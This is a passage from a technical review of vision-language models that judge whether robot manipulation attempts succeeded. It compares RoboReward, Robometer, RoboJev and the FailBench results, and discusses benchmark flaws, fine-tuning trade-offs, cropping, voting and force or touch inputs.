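The benchmark measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the true grade. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini was second with 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was eleventh with 0.906. Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 0.892 before the training.

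Mean absolute error is a weak measure of success detection. Suppose only a grade of 5 counts as success, and three episodes have true grades of 5, 2 and 1. One model predicts 5, 3 and 2, and another predicts 4, 2 and 2. Both have an error of 0.67, but only the first detects the success.

The two leading models also had advantages on this test. The fine-tuned model was trained on examples made by the same procedure as most of the test set. GPT-5 mini helped write the test examples and removed those whose grades it disagreed with. One person then checked each remaining example, but the screen showed GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which could have influenced their decision.

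RoboArena is the fairest part of the benchmark because its failures are real. It makes up over a third of the test episodes but counts as only one of 23 equally weighted groups in the overall score. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error on RoboArena by 9%, from 0.847 to 0.768, and reduced its average error on the other groups by 26%. But it raised the error in three groups, including one with a robot setting tables and making coffee, where the error went from 0.700 to 1.200.

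Lee and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of the artificial failures:

| Training of the 4B model | Error, all groups | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Fine-tuning without artificial failures made the model worse overall. Its training data contained failures only from RoboArena, so it probably learned to give high grades to everything that looked like the other datasets. Adding both kinds of artificial failure corrected this but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures were real. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general judge needs artificial failures to cover many robots and scenes. That may be right, but the failures in the benchmark's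 other groups are also artificial, so it can't measure how much the method helps with real failures on those robots.

They also collected errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one episode, the robot had to open a drawer but never got a secure hold on the handle, and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave the episode a score of 5. When asked to describe the video, it correctly identified the objects on the table but said that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. In another episode, the drawer did open, but the model gave a score of 2. Its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle.

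Finally, the team used the grades to train a real robot arm. The arm's policy produces actions by refining random noise, and the reinforcement learning changed only the noise from which it started. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes. Neither task was in the judge's training data. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
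|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes to two, is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but the gap between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance on either task. The team doesn't report repeated training runs, though, and reinforcement learning results can vary between runs. The test also favored the fine-tuned judge, because its training set included about 3,800 examples from the same type of arm.

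### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to assign a grade or a progress score to a failed attempt. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and pushes it halfway back, the task could be called 20% complete or 50%. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang and colleagues used this idea to build Robometer, the reward model that has already served as a baseline in several comparisons. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated episodes. The collection includes many failed attempts without progress labels.

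During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It learns three things at once, and the total loss is their sum:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the better video. The progress loss applies to individual frames of the first video. In a demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of those levels. The success loss applies to a yes-or-no prediction for each frame, with a target of 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for all earlier ones.

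These targets contain noise of their own. A robot that pauses for three seconds makes no progress, but its target keeps rising. A failed attempt avoids this problem because it needs only a comparison. The team formed the pairs in three ways:

- A success is better than a failure at the same task, and an attempt with a higher progress score is better than one with a lower score.
- A video that matches the instruction is better than a video of another task, whose progress target is zero throughout.
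- A video played forwards is better than a version in which part of it runs backwards.

The main test used 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. One measure was Kendall's rank correlation between the model's final rewards and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward's 4B model 0.50 and its 8B model 0.47. This measure probably puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because its five grades produce many ties, which count towards neither share.

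Training Robometer on RoboReward's data gave 0.55. That version and RoboReward 4B start from the same model, so the training method seems to account for about a third of the improvement and the larger dataset for the rest.

Removing parts of the training shows how much the comparisons contributed. With progress targets alone, the correlation was 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised it to 0.54, and including failures raised it to 0.64. For the same three versions, the correlation between reward and time in successful videos was 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, so a developer who measured only progress on successful demonstrations would have seen almost no reason to collect failures.

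Liang and colleagues then trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to judge when each attempt had succeeded. In about 45 minutes, success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but didn't improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

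With 20 trials for each policy, the difference is suggestive on the first task and clear on the second. But the comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, and RoboReward was built to grade finished episodes rather than to supply a reward throughout an episode. Robometer also has trouble with wrong objects, as *CriticHack* found more wrong-object failures under its reward than under the true one.

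The team also report that policies trained on a fixed mixture of good and poor episodes did 2.4 times as well with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, including 70 failures, Robometer detected failures with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

Other people's tests of Robometer disagree widely. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on low-cost arms in *TOPReward*, but Chen measured 0.777 on the SO-101, one of the same types of arm. Chen also tested it on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, using a collection that Robometer's own contributors published. Robometer scored 0.818 there, while the general model that Chen used as his starting point scored 0.900. Training on a million robot trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee a better judge than a larger general model,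 though the training may still have helped, since the general model is nearly seven times as large.

A judge can also be trained to compare single frames. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, ran the same policy repeatedly from each starting position until they had both a success and a failure. They then paired frames from the same moment in the two attempts and trained a 7B model to prefer the frame from the success. They also paired frames from two moments in one successful attempt, with the later frame preferred. This method only needs labels for the outcomes of whole attempts. Some pairs will still be wrong, since an attempt that eventually fails may be level with the successful one, or ahead of it, early on.

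On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the fine-tuned model chose the better of two frames 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3. A version trained without examples of failure reached 88.6% overall, but its accuracy on pairs of a success and a failure was 26% lower. Using the full model to choose among possible actions, based on a video model's prediction of each result, improved policy success by an average of 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. But a model like this can't count successes, because the better of two frames may still show a failure.

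### A fine-tuned yes or no

RoboJev-27B, the detector in Chen's paper, returns the probability of success directly. Chen started from a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, JEV-27B-VL, and left its image-processing layers frozen. He trained a small set of added weights in the language layers, which took about five and a half hours on seven H100 processors. The loss for training example i is

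L_i = w_i · CE(y_i, q_θ(x_i)) + λ · a(x_i) · KL(q_0(x_i) ‖ q_θ(x_i))

Here y is the label, q_θ is the probability of success or failure from the model being trained, and q_0 is the starting model's probability. The first term is cross-entropy with a weight w. Within each data source, w is larger for the rarer outcome, and is 0.5 for artificial failures. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The switch a(x) is 1 for research datasets and 0 for community videos and the SO-101 data, so the second term applies only to the research data. Its strength λ is 1.

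The effect of the anchor is easiest to see for a single example. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of success is

p = (w·y + λ·q_0) / (w + λ)

If the label is "success", w is 1 and the starting model gives success a probability of 0.6, the best prediction is 0.8 instead of 1. This also protects against some label noise. Suppose a shortened video still shows a success but is labeled "failure". If the starting model gives success a probability of 0.95, the best prediction is 0.95/1.5, or 0.63, which is still on the correct side of 0.5.

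Chen trained on 52,598 episode records. Over half came from the Robometer collection, including nearly 10,000 that originated in RoboReward. Another 10,216 were public community episodes labelled by other models. He kept a label only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave success a probability of at least 0.9 or both gave it at most 0.1. He also dropped any label that contradicted an available verdict from Claude Opus 5.5. This filtering removes many uncertain labels but not errors that the models share, and it also removes many of the difficult episodes from which a new judge could learn most.

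The main results compare the detector with its starting model and with general models. Balanced accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Input | SO-101, balanced accuracy | SO-101, AUROC | Unfamiliar settings, balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar settings, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames | 95.2 | 0.993 | 78.2 | 0.890 |
| Starting model | 10 frames | 88.1 | 0.979 | 79.4 | 0.900 |
| Starting model | 4 frames | 87.7 | 0.983 | 77.4 | 0.880 |
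| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3 | 0.987 | 77.8 | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8 | 0.989 | 79.1 | 0.865 |

RoboJev and the ten-frame starting model had the same input, so the first two rows give the only fair comparison. On the 268 SO-101 episodes, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by 7.1 points (95% interval: 3.0 to 11.5). It also reduced calibration error from 0.114 to 0.032.

Fine-tuning helped mostly on familiar tasks. Two of the eight SO-101 tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, were missing from the robot training data. On their 80 test episodes, RoboJev scored 92.5% and the starting model 91.3%, a difference of one episode. Astra and Sol both scored 96.3% with only four frames.

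In unfamiliar laboratories and on unfamiliar robots, RoboJev ranked episodes slightly worse than its starting model. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.022 to +0.003, so there could be a small loss or no change, but a substantial gain is unlikely. RoboJev had a higher AUROC than Astra there, but so did the starting model, even with the same number of frames, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the advantage. RoboJev's calibration error was also higher there, at 0.148, and its AUROC fell to 0.776 when it had only the final frames.

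Of the 200 community videos, 65 were too ambiguous to score. On the other 135, the leading models were practically tied. RoboJev judged 126 correctly (93.3%), one fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 (94.1%) and one more than Astra and Sol (92.6% each). Astra, Sol and Opus had helped to label RoboJev's training data, so RoboJev may have inherited some of their errors as well as their accuracy.

Chen is the paper's only author, and no one has independently replicated the results. He also inspected the test sets while developing the model, which may have made the final figures somewhat too high. He discloses this and has published the individual predictions, so others can at least check the arithmetic. He didn't test how RoboJev responds to reworded instructions, and he hasn't yet used it to train a policy.

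RoboJev is cheap to run. It takes about 0.26 seconds per episode on one H100, which comes to $0.19 per 1,000 episodes before the costs of loading video and keeping the machine available. The starting model is the same size and would cost about the same to run, so the only benefit of fine-tuning is the extra accuracy on the SO-101.

### Gains at home and losses elsewhere

Chen's smaller experiments show the exchange more clearly than his main result. After fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model, he added only part of the learned change to its weights and tested several proportions:

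| Share of the change added | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar settings, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| 100% | 89.1% | 61.4% |

Applying all of the change instead of a quarter of it gained 5 points on the SO-101 and lost 11 elsewhere. AUROC in the other laboratories also fell, from 0.820 to 0.750, which means the model became worse at telling successes from failures there, so a poorly placed threshold can't explain the whole loss. Going beyond 75% of the change brought no further gain even on the SO-101.

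The larger model's performance fell far less, possibly in part because of the anchor. In the unfamiliar settings, RoboJev-27B had an AUROC of 0.890 when trained with the anchor and 0.847 when trained without it. Chen trained each version only once, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model this way. Training on comparisons improved Robometer's ranking of attempts on robots that were new to it, and RoboReward got better at grading many datasets. Both were trained on far more varied robot data than the SO-101 set-up could supply. But in the wider comparison by Navasardyan and colleagues, models fine-tuned for failure detection scored below the pretrained models they came from.

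Broad robot training can also make later training on local data more effective. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and the general model it was built from on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot attempts with failures and corrections. After fine-tuning, the general model's rank correlation with the true order of attempts was only 0.10, although its progress scores rose fairly steadily over time. Robometer's correlation rose from 0.44 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after it.

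A laboratory that fine-tunes a judge for its own robot can therefore expect the clearest gains on the tasks it labels. If the judge must also work elsewhere, the laboratory needs to compare it with the starting model on labelled episodes from other robots. Chen did this before choosing how much of the change from fine-tuning to add to the 27B model. He required the model's AUROC to stay within 0.005 of the starting model's on each of four validation sources. The model with the full change met this requirement, but its AUROC on the eight unfamiliar domains was 0.009 lower than the starting model's.

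## How accurate vision-language judges are across robots, laboratories and kinds of failure

Most of the accuracies so far were each measured on a single source, and even the eight unfamiliar domains that Chen used belong to one published collection. Such a score depends on the source's cameras, tasks and definition of failure as well as on the judge. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues tried to separate these influences by running 13 detectors on recordings from 14 public sources.

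### Fourteen sources and their labels

FailBench contains 2,197 episodes: 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. The episodes come from twelve sources that used real robots and two that used simulators. The team screened about 30 collections and kept those that showed a robot carrying out a task, came with outcome labels, and added a new robot, type of task or type of failure. Six of the real-robot sources were existing failure benchmarks, and the others came from policy evaluations, tests of reward models and general data collection.

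About three quarters of the failures in FailBench happened by accident, such as when a robot running a policy lost its grip on an object. In most of the others, a person made the mistake on purpose or researchers constructed the failure from an existing recording. All of them are execution failures, in which the robot attempted a sensible action that didn't work. FailBench leaves out planning failures, in which the intended action was wrong.

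FailBench keeps the labels of its original sources, so the meaning of "success" varies between them. In RH20T, a large collection of remote-controlled episodes, the operator rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and FailBench counts a rating of 2 or higher as a success. In BotFails, which has staged mishaps in kitchen tasks, one anomalous frame makes the whole episode a failure, even if the robot recovers. In PhAIL, a bin-picking evaluation, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts. A judge whose prompt gives only the task instruction has no information about these rules.

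Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of FailBench's samples by hand and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels. They also dropped the middle grades, such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress", from three sources. FailBench therefore has fewer borderline cases than a working robot would produce, which probably makes it easier.

### One judge, very different scores

Each detector received the instruction and the recording, as video if it accepted video and otherwise as 32 evenly spaced frames. Where developers had published a prompt for their model, the team used it. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for six of the detectors on five example sources. The mean covers 13 sources, weighted equally. It excludes the remaining source, REFLECT, because balanced accuracy is undefined for a source that contains only failures.

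| Detector | Mean | RoboFAC | PhAIL | ArmnetBench | RH20T | REASSEMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 90 | 89 | 71 | 60 | 60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75 | 95 | 67 | 78 | 71 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 85 | 67 | 69 | 63 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 69 | 90 | 77 | 68 | 62 | 49 |
| Guardian (specialist) | 63 | 70 | 50 | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| RoboReward-8B (specialist) | 62 | 82 | 70 | 66 | 63 | 50 |

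The best judge was wrong about roughly one episode in four on average, but few individual sources had error rates close to that. A developer who tested Gemini only on RoboFAC's staged failures would expect it to misjudge one episode in ten, but it misjudged four in ten on REASSEMBLE, a collection of assembly work.

The two leaders are practically tied. Gemma leads 76% to 74% if all the episodes are pooled instead of averaged by source. In later runs with more deterministic settings, Gemini averaged 77.3% and Gemma 76.8%. Gemma's score on the same 100 RoboArena episodes rose from 70% to 80% between the two runs, so a difference of a few points on one source means little. PhAIL has only 13 successes, so judging one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by almost 4 points.

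The 13 detectors ranked in nearly the same order on the simulated sources as on the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The simulated sources were less useful for measuring the gaps between detectors. Gemini led Qwen3-VL-8B by 8 points on real robots but by only 2 in simulation.

### Why the specialists' published scores mislead

All five detectors built for robot failures scored below every general model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. Yet some of these detectors had published scores above 80%.

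RoboFAC-7B, the model that labels almost everything a failure, shows how this can happen. Its recognition rates in FailBench, 1.000 for failures and 0.067 for successes, almost reproduce the published 80.6% on its developers' mix of 960 failures and 244 successes:

(960 × 1.000 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 976 / 1,204 = 81.1%

Only 16 of the 976 correct verdicts are on successes. The close match is partly luck, because FailBench's 60 RoboFAC episodes are too few to estimate the two rates precisely. A detector that recognises 30 failures out of 30 could have a true rate of 88%, which would lower the result to about 72%. But the test set's mix of outcomes clearly makes a detector of this kind look good.

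The test set for ViFailback-8B, another specialist, is even more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" would score 89.0%. The general model that ViFailback-8B started from has a published score of 90.0%, which is almost no help in judging whether it can recognise a success.

Navasardyan and colleagues came much closer to reproducing Guardian's published scores. They measured 85% on edited BridgeData episodes and 74% on a UR5 arm, compared with the 85% and 77% its developers reported. But both test sets come from Guardian's own developers. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 59.6%, while InternVL3-8B, the general model it was built from, averaged 63.9%.

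The team ran all five specialists against their starting models with the same prompts, settings and inputs:

| Specialist | Specialist, mean | Starting model, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

All five are lower, but only the middle three differences are large enough to matter. Guardian is level overall because its gains on its own benchmark cancel its losses elsewhere. FailSense and its starting model are both at chance, so fine-tuning had no above-chance accuracy to reduce. RoboReward was trained to give grades from 1 to 5 and may lose some accuracy on yes-or-no judgments. It didn't beat its starting model even on episodes from its own benchmark, where both scored 71%.

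Navasardyan and colleagues suspect that constructed failures carry traces of how they were made, and that a detector can learn to recognise those traces instead of the failure. Guardian's results partly fit this idea, since its biggest gain over its starting model, 29 points, was on the edited BridgeData episodes. But it also gained 16 points on the UR5 episodes, where a real policy had failed by itself, so familiarity with the robot and the cameras must have helped too.

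A second group, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), saw the same kind of loss and found a way to avoid it. In *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, they trained PRIMO R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that estimates a task's progress from 0 to 100, and tested it without further training on RoboFail, a benchmark of robot failures. The starting model scored 57.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning lowered the score to 51.0%, which the team attributes to the model copying the format of the examples.

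They continued with reinforcement learning. For each training clip, the model writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a progress estimate, and an estimate earns more reward the closer it is to the true value:

reward = 1 − |estimate − true progress| / 100

If the true progress is 60 and the estimates are 50, 60, 80 and 90, the rewards are 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.85, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. There is also a reward for following the required format. Nobody has to label the reasoning.

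With both stages, PRIMO R1 reached 67.0% on RoboFail, level with Gemini 2.0 Flash and above GPT-4o at 63.0%. That is still poor for a success detector, since about a third of the answers are wrong. The figure isn't comparable with those from FailBench, because it is plain accuracy and RoboFail also tests whether an action is possible. The result suggests that the fine-tuning method matters as well as the data.

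### Movement is easy to see, contact is not

Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed a small share of the recordings that detectors had misjudged, without a fixed protocol, and present their findings as interpretation rather than measurement. Accuracy didn't seem to depend on the type of robot or on whether the task was picking, pushing or inserting. The detectors mostly caught failures that were obvious from which object had moved, such as picking up an item of the wrong colour. They mostly missed failures in which the gripper closed on nothing, a grasp slipped or an object ended up in the wrong place.

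This is partly because some failures change very little of the image. Suppose an image 640 pixels wide covers one metre of table, so each pixel covers about 1.6 mm. A cup that moves 30 cm shifts by nearly 200 pixels, but a peg that stops 3 mm short of its seat is only about two pixels out of place, and the gripper may hide the gap. Many systems also shrink the image before the model receives it.

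Vision-language judges sometimes accept the wrong object. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted the wrong can of cola in simulated videos from Saurabh and colleagues, and RoboReward rewarded a robot for picking up the wrong toy. Two cans of the same shape differ only in their print, which is a small detail in a wide shot.

REASSEMBLE is the hardest source in FailBench, where the 13 detectors averaged 52% on it. A person guides a robot arm through assembly and disassembly on a standard task board, and each clip shows a single action, such as aligning, twisting or releasing a part. The clips come from two outside cameras and one on the wrist. No detector exceeded 60% in the main comparison. In later runs, Gemma reached 61% on the full images and 65% when the team blacked out everything except the decisive region. With 124 clips, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 9 points,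 so we can conclude only that the best judges perform somewhere between chance and a mediocre level.

Contact may not be the only reason, since the team also mentions the task board's small parts and the specialised knowledge it requires. They didn't measure how well people judge the same clips, so some of the errors might be unavoidable with these cameras.

A different benchmark, *RoboProcessBench* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models can learn to detect at least some kinds of contact in images. It has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on moments within an episode, partly drawn from RH20T and REASSEMBLE. Xia, Shi and colleagues derived the correct answers from recorded signals, such as forces and gripper positions, but gave the models only images and text. One question is whether "effective task-relevant contact" has been established, as worded in the current version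 of the paper, *Robo2Process* (2026).

Models without special training were more accurate at judging contact than progress within a single step, where the best of them scored 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. After fine-tuning, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 77.2% on questions about the current state, which include contact. They improved less at predicting whether an attempt would succeed. It is also easier to see whether a part has been touched than whether it is properly seated, so these results don't contradict the ones on REASSEMBLE.

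The models were also close to chance at ordering three shuffled frames, even after fine-tuning. A judge must be able to order frames to tell an insertion from a removal. But Xia and colleagues limited each answer to 32 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Cameras that disagree, and the lean towards success

In one FailBench episode, a robot had to put grapes in a box but never closed its gripper. The grapes appear to be in the gripper from the first camera, but the other two cameras show them still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered "success", saying that the grapes were inside the gripper.

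Grapes on the table behind an open gripper can appear to be between its fingers, just as a cube behind another can appear to be on top of it. A second viewpoint resolves the ambiguity, but only if the judge checks whether all the images are consistent with one arrangement of objects. In this case, the judge relied on the image that looked most like success.

The reasoning Gemma wrote before its verdicts contains other examples. It wrote that a toy might be only at the mouth of a drawer, then answered "success" without settling the matter. After a failed attempt at stacking, it wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It counted a bolt as inserted once the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty, but Gemma wrote that it had checked and that the apple was clearly visible inside.

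Navasardyan and colleagues conclude from such cases that judges treat success as the default and require proof of failure. Almost all of their evidence comes from one model, and they looked mainly at its mistakes. The paper doesn't list false positives and false negatives separately, but its figures for how much the detectors' errors overlap allow a rough estimate of each.

The overlap between two detectors is the number of episodes both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. RoboFAC-7B made about 980 errors, nearly all of them successes that it called failures. Any error that another detector shares with it is therefore almost certainly a rejected success. If the two detectors made A and B errors, then

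shared errors = overlap × (A + B) / (1 + overlap)

Gemini made about 570 errors. Its error overlap with RoboFAC-7B is 0.11, which works out to about 155 shared errors. For Gemma, the overlap is 0.28.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | about 570 | about 530 |
| Successes called failures | about 155 | about 330 |
| Failures called successes | about 415 | about 200 |
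| Sensitivity | about 85% | about 68% |
| Specificity | about 65% | about 83% |

The overlaps with Qwen3-VL-2B, which calls almost everything a success, lead to nearly the same numbers. Gemini leans towards success, and it caught only 12 of the 30 failures in REFLECT. Gemma, whose reasoning the team read, seems to lean the other way overall. Its explanations show how a judge can reach a false positive, but they don't establish that judges in general lean towards success. Saurabh and colleagues also found opposite leanings in two general models, so a laboratory has to measure the leaning of the model it uses.

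### More reasoning

Gemma's explanations averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. According to the paper's abstract, this is a sign that more reasoning effort doesn't help. But a model probably writes more about difficult episodes, and Gemma might have done even worse on them with less reasoning. A proper test would vary the amount of reasoning on the same episodes.

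*RoboVista* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 474 multiple-choice questions that robotics experts had written for six fields, including surgery, farming and industry. Only some of the questions concern success, such as whether a surgical gripper has clamped a thread, which shows only in the gap between its jaws. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 56.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

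When Xie and colleagues told models to think step by step, accuracy on questions about the scene fell by 11 to 12 points for the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models and by less than 2 points for GPT-5 and the newer Qwen 3 models. Several models improved on planning questions, one by 8 points. Written reasoning seems to help models plan more than it helps them perceive the scene. Solved examples in the prompt lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points for all eight models that the team tested with them. The large gains from examples that Budzianowski and colleagues reported in progress scoring therefore may not carry over to other questions.

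### Voting and cropping

Different detectors often fail on different episodes, so Navasardyan and colleagues combined the three best by majority vote. The vote scored 78% and cost about three times as much as the best single model in that test, which scored 76%. The vote scored only 55% on REASSEMBLE.

The small gain shows that the detectors tend to be wrong on the same episodes. If their errors were independent, three detectors with accuracies of 77%, 75% and 69% would reach 83% by majority vote, and all three would be wrong on only about 40 episodes. They were all wrong on 134. (The paper says that "any" of the three got these episodes wrong, but Gemini alone made more than 500 errors, so it must mean all three.) Voting can't correct an error that most of the detectors share, and shared errors are more likely when the recording barely shows the outcome.

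Cropping the images worked slightly better. A first model, the localiser, receives the instruction and four frames from across the episode, and returns a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. It isn't given the outcome. A program crops images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves images from moving cameras whole. The judge then works exactly as before.

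With Gemini in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0015). But the effect varied widely between sources:

| Source | Full image | Cropped | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 69.3% | 80.0% | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 74.0% | 81.0% | 12 | 5 |
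| RH20T | 65.5% | 70.1% | 41 | 27 |
| REASSEMBLE | 56.7% | 59.1% | 12 | 9 |
| Edited BridgeData | 78.0% | 74.0% | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL | 91.8% | 87.3% | 3 | 9 |

About half of the net gain comes from SimplerEnv. Without it, cropping corrected 165 wrong verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average gain falls to 1.7 points. The evidence that cropping helps on real robots is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps overall.

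Further tests suggest why it helps. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini as the localiser, the mean rose from 76.8% to 78.7%. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well, at 78.4%, while enlarging the cropped region to the original image size gave only 77.4%. The benefit seems to come from removing distractions, since enlarging a crop adds no detail that the camera didn't record. The rectangle also has to suit the judge, as the same rectangles that raised Gemini's score on SimplerEnv by almost 11 points did not improve Gemma's.

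### More cameras, force, touch and sound

If one camera's image doesn't contain the evidence, another's might. The simplest way to combine views is to score each one separately and average the scores. *RMTL* (2026), a method for training robots with rewards from a vision-language model, does this with six cameras. In its example, the six scores for the same moment differ substantially, and the average is steadier than any single score. A steadier score isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If the gap under a peg is visible in only one of the six views, the average mostly reflects the other five.

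Combining camera views has shown only small benefits so far. Tu and colleagues recorded three real tasks with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and fine-tuned Robometer on both. The rank correlation between its progress estimates and true progress was between 0.844 and 0.849 with either camera alone, and 0.869 when the estimates from the two were averaged. *MVR* (2026) added a wrist camera to a reward model for ten simulated tasks. The trained policies succeeded 51% of the time with it and 54% without, a difference well within the variation between results. Policies trained with the wrist camera did clearly better at pulling out a peg and at pushing an object near a wall, where close contact matters, and slightly worse on some tasks that depend on large arm movements. Neither experiment measured how accurately the models judged success.

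Other sensors register contact directly. A peg that reaches the bottom of its hole produces a sudden rise in force, and a connector may click. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes force and sound as hard to infer reliably from images. *Many Senses, One World* (2026) combines cameras, touch, force and sound in a system with two robot hands, but uses them to control the hands rather than to judge the result.

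The clearest numbers for a general model also come from control. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on five tasks that depend on touch, with 20 trials each:

| What the model received | Task success |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch data only | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and a written description of the forces | 50% |
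| Camera images, touch images and the written description | 48% |

Written force measurements helped more than touch images, perhaps because general models were trained on far more numbers in text than pictures from touch sensors. A judge could receive the same kind of text after an episode, such as "the downward force rose to 12 newtons, then fell to zero when the gripper opened". Force data that helps a controller may not improve a judge's verdicts, because the controller can use it to correct its next movement, whereas the judge only has to recognise the result.

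The idea of detecting failures with several sensors predates vision-language judges. FINO-Net, a 2020 system whose data Chen used for validation, combines different sensors to do this. FailBench could be used to test directly whether the extra sensors help, because four of its sources recorded force or sound. Navasardyan and colleagues used only the images, as most current judges do, and leave the other signals to future work.

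### Newer models and other kinds of robot

FailBench appeared in September 2026 but doesn't include the strongest models of that autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Chen's results give some idea of how they might do, because his SO-101 episodes come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources. On FailBench's selection from ArmnetBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma 78%. On Chen's selection, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all scored between 92% and 93%, although they were given only four frames from one camera.

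Part of this gap must come from the choice of episodes. FailBench uses only the most successful of the seven policies in ArmnetBench, while Chen's test covers all seven, and weak policies probably fail in more obvious ways. FailBench also includes episodes with two arms. Even so, the gap is at least 14 points, so the newer models are probably better judges, at least on this robot.

The four models were much less accurate on Chen's 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, scoring between 74% and 79%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83% on 120 FailBench episodes that appear to come from the same collection, but this doesn't show that it's the better judge, because it received the whole video, and Navasardyan and colleagues had removed clips of partial progress and clips from a moving camera, then reviewed the labels by hand. Running the newer models on all of FailBench would give a fair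 comparison and show whether 60% is still the limit on contact-rich assembly.

FailBench includes only tabletop arms with two parallel jaws, not humanoids, mobile robots or hands with fingers. Only 98 of its episodes involve two arms. PRIMO R1's results suggest that judges may be less accurate on unfamiliar robots. Its progress estimates were off by 12 to 15 points out of 100 in the three environments it had trained on and by 21 points on a humanoid it had never encountered, though the humanoid also worked in unfamiliar places. A five-fingered hand also hides more of an object than two jaws do, so contact could be even harder to judge. In RoboVista, the best score was 76% on surgical questions and 48% on industrial ones.

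## How much human labelling the detectors need

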